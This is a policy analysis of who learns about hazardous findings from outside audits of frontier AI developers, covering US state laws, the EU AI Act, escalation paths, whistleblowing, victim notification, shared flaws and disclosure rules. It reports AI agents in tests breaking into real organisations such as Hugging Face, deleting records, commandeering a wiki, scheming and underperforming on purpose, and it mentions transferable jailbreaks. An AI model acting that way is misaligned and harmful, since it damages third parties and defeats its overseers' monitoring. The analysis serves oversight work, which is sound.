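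New York may be able to widen the duty without a new law. According to Wiley's summary, the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations, which may include extra reporting requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to report certain serious test results, though a developer might challenge such a rule for going beyond the legislature's definition of an incident.

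### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require an independent audit of AI developers. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on its safety framework, transparency reports and related duties. The auditor does not have to test any model, so may be more likely to find a missing risk assessment than working instructions for causing harm.

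The audit can still produce hazardous findings. Under the text the state senate passed in May 2026, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The unredacted versions could describe a safeguard's weaknesses in detail. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

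The auditor then gives its report to the company. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can request access to the report, but the company may still make the permitted redactions. The Illinois General Assembly therefore required an audit without requiring the auditor, or explicitly allowing it, to send its full findings to the state.

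A company has good reason to keep a usable attack on its safeguards out of a public report, but less reason to keep it out of a copy that goes only to the state, which could store it securely. Under the same text, the Illinois Freedom of Information Act does not apply to any unredacted report that the state holds, or to the auditor's notes and working papers. Giving the state full access would therefore not have made the attack public, although it would have created another copy that could be stolen.

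### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition does not cover a test that only shows such harm is possible. It might cover a test that escapes its environment and causes serious damage, but it is less clear whether the duty applies to a model the company has never released.

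The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the Act. For signatories, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including theft of its weights;
- 10 days for a death;
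- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The code addresses outside testing more directly than the American laws do. It requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched for evaluators and found none. Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time of release, and attach any available reports from those evaluators as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A finding that a model can help with a biological weapon could therefore reach the regulator even if nobody has been hurt. If the auditor's contract forbids sharing the full report, the office may see only the developer's account of it.

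The duty still falls on the developer. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the code places no direct obligations on outside assurance providers. The developer must assign responsibility for checking its own risk management and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. This should bring serious weaknesses to the directors' attention, but the company decides how to organise the checks and who carries them out.

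Under the Act, the Commission, through its AI Office, can request documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without waiting for the company to volunteer information. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules on general-purpose models, including with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Signatories publish summaries of their risk reports, with sensitive details removed, where this is necessary to manage the risks.

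### Federal rules in the United States

The federal arrangement is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework, due within 60 days, that would let the government examine advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement. The administration reviewed a draft with Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on 4 August (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Fortune).

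Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a participating company must report a private auditor's findings, how quickly, or to which officials. The government will know about hazardous findings from its own tests, but there is no public rule on what it must do with them.

The government has leverage over developers even though participation is voluntary. In June it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned. A developer with a worrying audit result might therefore tell officials early to avoid a sudden order later. Or it might keep quiet, because telling them could delay the release. Clear rules on what happens after a report would make reporting early more attractive.

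The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the House of Representatives and imposes no duties unless it becomes law. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. An audit requirement doesn't by itself give a government the auditor's full findings, as the Illinois law shows. Federal law can also pre-empt SB 53, so a weak federal statute could leave Californian officials with less information than they get now.

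### Escalation when no law applies

When the law requires no report, the agreement between the auditor and the developer determines who can receive a finding next. Charnock and colleagues set out four options for embedded assessments.

Where there is **no formal route for escalation**, the auditor tells the developer, and the developer decides what to do. This is the easiest arrangement for a developer to accept, but it leaves the auditor with no formal way to escalate a finding if the developer does nothing. In METR's first embedded assessment, Anthropic fixed a gap in its monitoring within 24 hours of METR identifying it, although METR's public report describes no such route.

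The auditor must share its findings with a named senior employee who is formally accountable for the response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This prevents the team under review from handling its own failures informally. It may also help with legal deadlines, since a dated report to a senior officer makes it harder for the company to claim later that it knew nothing. But the officer works for the company, and may play down a problem or lack the authority to delay a profitable release.

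Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body that can overrule management. This could be the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. Reporting to such a body is useful only if it is independent enough to disagree with management and can enforce its decision.

The auditor writes a largely unredacted report for a government agency in cases such as a possible legal violation or an imminent safety threat. The agreement would define in advance what justifies a report, which agency receives it and what the auditor must still leave out. An agency may be able to investigate or order a repair when the board won't act. But developers may refuse to host auditors who can report them, at least while embedded assessments remain voluntary.

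For now, Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting to the named senior employee first, and to the board if a concern is serious or unresolved. They treat escalation to government as a high-priority extension for cases where the company's oversight has failed. This is a sensible starting point because only the developer can repair most weaknesses in its safeguards. It is less suitable when that employee and the board both want to release a model the auditor considers dangerous.

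They do not specify how serious a concern must be before it is escalated. A deadline would be easier to apply than a general test of seriousness. For example, the parties could agree that a critical finding goes to the board if the named employee has not approved a repair plan within 14 days, and to an agency if the board has not acted within another 14 days. Imminent dangers would be escalated immediately.

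A temporary auditor may not know whether the developer has fixed the problem, because someone who leaves after three weeks on site can't check unless the company invites them back. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments partly for this reason. A cheaper alternative would be to require the developer to send the auditor evidence of the repair by a fixed date, and to treat silence as a failure to repair.

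### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe their information shows that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the AI law.

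The employee can take the information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. This list doesn't include posting the information online or giving it to a journalist. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

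It is uncertain whether this protects an auditor's staff. The definition refers to "an employee" without saying whose, and many METR employees can fairly be said to assess the risk of critical safety incidents. If the definition includes them, a developer could not use an audit contract to stop them from going to the attorney general. But other provisions suggest that the legislature had the developer's own workforce in mind. For example, the developer must post notices of these rights in its workplaces and inform every new covered employee. An auditor's employee would take a considerable risk by relying on the broader reading before a court has accepted it.

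Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report. An employee who finds a broken safeguard therefore has a legal route to the board, but an outside auditor who finds the same fault has one only if the contract provides it or the auditor counts as a covered employee.

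Illinois has nearly the same protections and adds its emergency management agency to the permitted recipients. It also amended its general whistleblower law to ban retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the AI law, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, a legislation tracker's summary. The ban may stop an auditing firm from punishing an employee for such a report, but may do little to stop the developer from ending the firm's access. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so whistleblowers there must rely on the state's general employment law. That law covers some individual contractors as well as employees, but an auditing firm's salaried staff don't obviously qualify for protection against the developer.

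The EU offers outside testers the clearest protection. Its whistleblower directive covers a company's employees and people who work for its contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Since August 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so a frightening test result doesn't qualify if the developer has followed every rule. An auditor based in San Francisco might also struggle to use European law against an American company.

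Charnock and colleagues would fill some of these gaps by contract. They recommend that audit agreements preserve whistleblowing rights, include exceptions to confidentiality, and protect individual evaluators from retaliation by both the developer and their own organisation. They acknowledge that it may be hard to define which information an evaluator could disclose. A contract could, for example, allow a tester to tell an agency that a model produced weapon instructions and that the company ignored the finding, without allowing the tester to email the instructions.

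### What a developer's staff can tell an auditor

Auditors also learn about problems from a developer's staff, who may be unsure what they are allowed to say. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. A written list of what employees may share, and with whom, would reduce this risk.

The AI whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 may not cover disclosures to an outside auditor. A private auditor such as METR is not a government authority and has no power over the developer's employees, so it doesn't fit any of the categories of recipient that the law lists. An employee who reports a concern to the attorney general has a clearer claim to protection than one who reports it to the company's auditor.

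## Who else must be told when a finding affects outsiders?

When a finding affects people outside the audit, telling the developer is only the first step. For example, a test may have broken into an outside company's systems, or a weakness in one developer's safeguards may also exist in a competitor's.

### Tests that broke into real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environments. The models had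 been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of records that the company found while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a separate case in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs at the institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model carried out the other two. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

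| | Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic's fourth incident | The AI Security Institute's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | April 2026 onwards | January 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | Anthropic, in August | The institute's security team, on 28 July |
| Who told those affected | Anthropic, from 27 July | Anthropic, before its September report | The institute, with GitHub's help in reaching GitHub users |
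| When the public heard | 30 July | September | 4 August |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published.

A promise to notify victims quickly does little to help them unless someone monitors the tests as they run. At Anthropic, most of the delay came before anyone looked at the records. Once it had identified the first three incidents, it took three days, including a weekend, to start contacting the organisations. But the oldest of those incidents was by then about three months old, and whoever was affected in January waited at least six months. The AI Security Institute noticed the behaviour in its tests within about three days because its security team was watching network traffic, and it stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but it concluded that monitoring built for the test could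 have caught the behaviour sooner.

Outsiders sometimes notice an attack without learning where it came from. A volunteer who maintained a public software project rejected malicious code from one of the institute's agents, but had no obvious way to know it came from a government test. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, suggests that Congress ask whether OpenAI noticed the intrusion before Hugging Face did, since state laws probably won't compel the company to answer.

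### What to tell the victims

The victim of an intrusion needs more detail than anyone else outside the audit. It needs to know which systems the model entered and when, what data the model copied or changed, and which passwords and keys to replace. It doesn't need the parts of the transcript that show what else the model can do.

The tester's records also become more sensitive, because they may contain the victim's passwords and customer data. Anthropic published a transcript of one incident but initially withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason, but withholding transcripts also spares the company some embarrassment, so it helps that METR has access to them under its agreement to investigate the incidents.

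Customers whose data the model reached may also have a right to know. Under EU data-protection law, a company that learns of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The company can't notify anyone if only the tester knows about the breach.

Testers should tell victims at once what happened to their systems and leave the explanation of the model's behaviour for later, because early accounts can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. It withdrew that judgement in September because it had relied too heavily on the models' own stated reasoning. A fuller analysis found that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted evidence that their targets were real. The September report also disclosed that one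 model had deleted records, which the July report had not mentioned.

An audit contract should name the party that contacts victims. Anthropic contacted them in one case and the tester did in the other, but without an agreement each side could wait for the other to act. The contract could also name a fallback contact for victims who don't answer, such as their hosting provider or a national cybersecurity response team.

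### METR's search of its own tests

METR also tests AI agents, so it searched its own records for similar intrusions. On 31 August 2026, METR announced that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a more detailed update soon. METR had not published that update by 5 November, judging by the titles on its list of posts.

The result is reassuring but provisional, because METR did not say how many test runs it had checked or how it had searched them, and Anthropic's first search had missed an incident.

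METR may also hear about intrusions that it didn't cause. If a developer tells METR in confidence that a test has broken into somebody's systems, the victim still depends on the developer for a warning.

### Flaws that several developers share

A fault in a test environment can affect more than one developer. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular found a case in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website. Anthropic and OpenAI had both worked with Irregular, so a warning about one company's tests was relevant to the other. Irregular was best placed to give that warning because it knew who its customers were.

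AI models can share flaws too, because developers use similar training methods and much of the same public data. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes jailbreaks that were developed on models anyone can download and then tried on commercial ones. They often worked on models from OpenAI and Google but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers told the companies before publishing. As academics without an audit contract, they needed nobody's permission to tell them.

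Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a reporting system for flaws in general-purpose AI, partly because so many of them transfer. It has three parts:

- a standard flaw report, in which the finder identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and estimates how serious it is and whom it affects;
- disclosure programmes at AI developers, which would accept more than conventional security bugs and protect good-faith researchers from legal action;
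- a coordination centre that routes each report to every affected party, including rival developers and companies that build products on the model.

Software coordinators such as CERT/CC can often identify the affected vendors by checking whose products contain the faulty code. A coordination centre for AI couldn't look up which models share a weakness in the same way, because developers keep most details of their training secret. It would have to try a jailbreak on each model to find out which ones are affected.

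Researchers have since built the standard report form, FLARE-AI, and a few developers have set up disclosure programmes. The system for routing reports to every affected developer is less complete. The finder chooses who receives a FLARE-AI report, so a finder who doesn't realise that a rival's model is affected may leave that company out. No organisation seems to have taken on testing each serious flaw against every major model. The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement for sharing safeguard information covers only its own members.

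Sending every jailbreak to every developer would be risky, because any recipient could leak it. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak before the others have fixed it. If ten developers receive it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If the centre first tests the jailbreak and sends it only to the three developers whose models fail, the chance falls to about 6%. The centre should therefore test before it sends, but it would need the developers' permission, since their terms of use may forbid such tests.

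The developers would also have to agree on a publication date. If the fastest one announces what it has fixed, attackers learn what to try on models that haven't been fixed yet.

### When one client's secrets concern another

Auditors that work for several developers are well placed to spot shared flaws. METR, for example, tested Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026. In October it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

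Suppose an auditor finds a blind spot in developer A's monitoring and suspects that developer B has the same one. If A's contract resembles OpenAI's 2025 clauses, the finding is A's confidential information, and the auditor can't tell B or a coordination centre about it without A's written permission.

Suppose B hires the same auditor in October. Under the same clauses, the auditor isn't supposed to let the March finding guide its search, but its staff can't forget what they know. If they find the same blind spot at B, A could accuse them of misusing its secrets. The auditor could avoid this by sending different people, but they might miss the blind spot. Either way, B's monitoring has gone seven months with a blind spot that someone outside the company suspected.

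A may have good reasons to refuse permission. Warning B in detail would reveal A's defences to a competitor, and a leak from B could expose A before it finishes its repairs. But A loses little if B stays vulnerable, so it has no strong incentive to agree.

A's consent would be easier to get before there is a finding to argue about. The contract could let the auditor warn other developers once A has had 30 days to make repairs. The warning would describe the kind of weakness and how to check for it safely, without naming A or giving details of its system. B might still guess where the warning came from, because there are only a few large developers. That risk seems acceptable for A, which would receive the same kind of warning when an auditor found a flaw at B.

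### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in internet cryptography that no single company can repair. They found the weaknesses in their own tests, so no audit contract limited who they could tell. The case is still the best recent example of how developers handle a finding that affects almost everyone.

The companies told the US government first. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly and then consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the affair began with private conversations over the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified networks and spies on foreign communications. The companies had not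 broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public heard the news in a confusing order. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move to those standards faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that, also on 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

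Even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was, according to Caputo and colleagues. Three days later, the companies explained in their own statement that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had just announced. The second point would have been useful on 2 December and would have told an attacker very little. The companies may not have been ready, since VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than they expected. Developers who tell a government first give up some control over when everyone else finds out, so they should have a public explanation ready from the start.

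Withholding the methods was probably right, because defenders can replace their encryption without knowing how the attack works. They do need to know which algorithms to replace first, and the companies did not name any. The NSA tells operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, which partly fills this gap, but its guidance is mainly for the government's most sensitive systems.

Keeping the whole matter private for months also delayed a warning that would have helped anyone whose messages must stay secret for years. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it learns how. If the conversations did begin in the summer, US officials had months to prepare, while most banks and hospitals apparently did not.

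In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, objects to the secrecy and to the NSA's leading role. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He also thinks NIST, the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, should speak for the government. The NSA has a conflict of interest because a weakness that endangers American networks may also help it read foreign messages. Briefing more people would increase the risk of a leak, but a few outside experts could check the claim that there is no immediate threat, which the public otherwise has to take on trust.

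### The dispute over pausing research

The NSA reportedly also tried to limit further discoveries. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this.

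Later accounts differ on how far the pause went. VandeHei also reports a request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. In a 7 December update, Soghoian cites a Reuters report and describes a shutdown the NSA has already imposed and rules it has proposed for future research. Anthropic and OpenAI mention no pause in their joint statement. They say they have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

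Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei's article. A pause would reduce that risk because attacks that haven't been developed can't be stolen. The companies side with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian also says that telling AI companies to stop is unwise, and he expects it to fail.

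How much a pause would help depends on how far behind the adversaries are. US government testers found that a Chinese model was eight months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If the gap is the same in cryptography, a pause might delay an attack by some months. But Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their move to the new standards to take several years, and even their accelerated plan runs into the first half of 2027. Many organisations with fewer engineers will take longer. A pause could therefore help those that are already moving quickly, but it wouldn't last long enough to protect the rest.

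A pause could also interfere with safety testing. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. If the NSA's restrictions cover those tests, the companies might release a model without knowing whether its users could find the same weaknesses. If the tests are exempt, they could still produce the attacks the NSA wants to prevent.

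## Should an auditor be able to disclose without the developer's consent?

An auditor and a developer may disagree about whether to tell anyone else about a hazardous finding. The developer, the auditor, or a government body could have the final say. Each arrangement has serious supporters, most of whom would accept exceptions.

### Leaving the decision to the developer

OpenAI's 2025 clauses let the developer decide whether an auditor could disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed more independence for evaluators, although Anthropic still wants to approve reports from auditors new to its models.

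There are good reasons to let the developer control disclosure. Usually only the developer can repair a weak safeguard, so a disclosure it hasn't prepared for leaves people exposed. The developer also knows its systems better than the auditor does. An auditor who has spent three weeks studying one monitor may not realise that a harmless-looking sentence reveals how another works.

The most practical reason to require the developer's consent is to protect auditors' access to models. Most audits are voluntary, and a developer that fears an unwelcome report can offer less access next time. OpenAI let several outside organisations read its models' raw reasoning, which helped them identify models that were scheming or deliberately underperforming. Few auditors could find such behaviour without that access. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication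 of the findings, and accept that it might persuade more developers to take part. An unpublished audit is still useful because the developer learns about the weakness and can repair it.

But the need for a repair justifies only a delay. The fact that the developer knows more justifies giving it a chance to correct errors and remove specific passages, and it doesn't need a veto over the whole report to do that.

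Experience in 2026 also weakens the argument about access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for a report over which they had no right of approval. METR is unusually well known, though, and a newer auditor might not get the same terms. A developer can also narrow an auditor's access without refusing it, as Apollo Research says OpenAI did in December.

The main objection to requiring consent is that developers often gain from silence. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, points out that rigorous testing can delay launches and reduce revenue. He also cites a case in which agents run by OpenAI commandeered a little-known German wiki to post messages. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about this weeks before journalists made it public.

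A veto also distorts what the public learns from published audits. Suppose auditors complete 20 audits, five of which find serious problems, and developers block three of those five. Readers see 17 reports, of which two (12%) describe serious problems, although 25% of the completed audits found them. The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe would reduce this distortion, because the public would still learn the purpose and dates of a blocked audit.

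### Leaving the decision to the auditor

Charnock and colleagues want guarantees that developers cannot block publication of evaluators' findings, although they would allow narrow redactions. Google's Project Zero goes further for software flaws, publishing the details at a deadline whether or not the vendor agrees.

An auditor could have the right to publish after a deadline, or whenever it judges that publication would do more good than harm. A deadline is easier to defend because it gives the developer time to fix the problem. The broader right matters mainly in emergencies, for example if a developer plans to release a dangerous model in a week, long before a 90-day deadline would expire.

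Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes here in a personal capacity, makes a more general case for openness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so auditors can't simply check a company against a standard. They should investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. She expects three benefits:

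- Companies would learn from one another's safety work. Sharing detailed information privately with competitors is difficult, both socially and legally, so they mostly learn from what others publish.
- Scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but gain much less from faster development.
- Readers could judge the auditors, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

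Cotra accepts that auditors will have to negotiate redactions of intellectual property, and she doesn't argue for publishing without consent. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code. Cotra's argument still counts against giving developers a veto, because they could use it to withhold the evidence that outsiders need.

Her argument is strongest for the risks she writes about. An auditor might show that a company's monitoring is weak by reporting the share of misbehaving agents the monitoring missed, which is fairly safe to publish. But the best evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon may be the instructions it wrote, which would be dangerous to publish.

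A right to publish is also less useful if the auditor is afraid to use it, as METR's caution about unflattering claims suggests. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before taking a job at a company they assessed. But rotation is difficult because few people have the necessary expertise, and while audits are voluntary, the developer still decides which auditors to invite back. A publication deadline fixed in the contract may help more, because the auditor would be following an agreed rule and the developer would have less reason to treat publication as hostile.

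### The unilateralist's curse

If each auditor can decide alone whether to disclose, hazardous findings will be disclosed too often, even if every auditor is honest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the group will act too often, because only one member has to overestimate the benefits.

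Suppose five auditors independently discover the same dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten auditors, it would be 65%. In general, if each of *N* auditors has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance of a harmful release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

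The same problem arises in reverse when everyone has to agree. Suppose publication would do more good than harm, but each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any of them can veto publication, the finding stays secret 41% of the time.

Rules between these extremes do much better. The table uses the same 10% error rate in both directions and assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent.

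| Auditors who must favour publication | Chance that a harmful finding is published | Chance that a useful finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and colleagues also find that a majority vote comes close to the best possible result in their model. Real auditors would do worse if they all relied on the same misleading evidence. If they always made the same mistakes, both error rates would be 10% under every rule in the table.

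In a confidential audit, often only one auditor has the finding, so the risk of a harmful release in this example is 10%. The curse is a bigger problem for models that anyone can test and for transferable flaws that several auditors may find in different companies' models.

Another drawback of a vote is that the auditors must share the dangerous finding to discuss it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an auditor could instead imagine how a majority of the others would vote and act on that, or demand stronger evidence of benefit before publishing. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act if the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of four decision-makers should wait until it exceeds one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. Auditors could also follow a common rule, as a group of scientific journals did in the early 2000s when they agreed to screen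 papers for potential misuse and seek outside advice.

If the developer has a veto, its mistaken objection can keep a useful finding secret. Suppose the auditor and the developer must both agree, and each wrongly objects 10% of the time, independently. A useful finding then stays secret 19% of the time. If self-interest raises the developer's rate to 40%, the figure rises to 46%. Also requiring approval from a government body with a 10% error rate would raise it to 51%. These rates are illustrative, but each extra approval makes wrongful secrecy more likely.

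Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that more conformity would have made history go better. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the curse doesn't affect every group, since people who know about it can allow for it.

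An auditor who reveals that a company has ignored a safety warning is much like Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. An auditor who publishes a weapon recipe is closer to the staff of *The Progressive*, who decided that challenging nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build a hydrogen bomb. The unilateralist's curse is a much stronger argument against publishing the recipe than against revealing the ignored warning, because nobody can take the recipe back.

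### Leaving the decision to a government

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a government coordinator for dangerous AI abilities. Hochberg wants developers to report incidents and repairs to an independent body, which need not be part of a government.

A government can compare a finding with secret intelligence, test it in a secure laboratory and warn hospitals or DNA suppliers. It may also have the power to order a repair. Unlike the developer, it doesn't directly lose revenue when a launch is late. The US testing centre also has relevant experience, having completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models (Fortune, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing.

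However, Hochberg finds no existing body with both the access and the mandate to receive every kind of report from every developer. The US centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would use most of the US budget.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration plans to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to the director of its science policy office and the National Cyber Director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

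Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters reply that working closely with the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the centre's silence makes this hard to check. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that writing the centre into law would help protect it from political influence.

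Until that happens, it would be unwise to let this body alone decide whether the public hears about a finding. An auditor could still report the finding to it, but also to a second recipient such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Each extra recipient could leak the details, but two governments are less likely than one to suppress the same warning.

### How financial auditors go over a board's head

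Financial auditing in the United States combines parts of all three arrangements. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, gives the company a chance to put things right, then requires its auditor to make sure that the regulator finds out. The regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). PCAOB's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024), a guide from the staff of the board that oversees these auditors, explains most of the steps:

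1. An auditor who learns of a possible illegal act works out whether it is likely to have happened. If so, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
2. The auditor reports directly to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard report as a result.
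3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must give its own report to the SEC within one more business day.

According to FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences*, the auditor can resign at the last step but must still report. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over its report to the SEC. SEC (1997), the rule that put these requirements into practice, sets out the same order, in which the auditor informs the board, then the company notifies the SEC, and then the auditor reports to the SEC.

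None of this gives the auditor a right to publish. The reports are non-public, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts them to the same extent as the SEC's investigative records.

Companies and auditors rarely reach the last two steps. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total. The most detailed account of what happened to them is an older review by the congressional watchdog, GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), which counted 29 reports by May 2003. The SEC had brought actions against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes after the company had corrected the problem.

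The numbers may be low because the threat of a report is often enough to make management act. The accountants' professional body told the GAO that managers or boards usually act once an auditor raises a problem, and the SEC says the requirement gives auditors more leverage over management. But some auditors probably stay silent when they should report. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four reports it had received. These figures can't show which explanation matters more.

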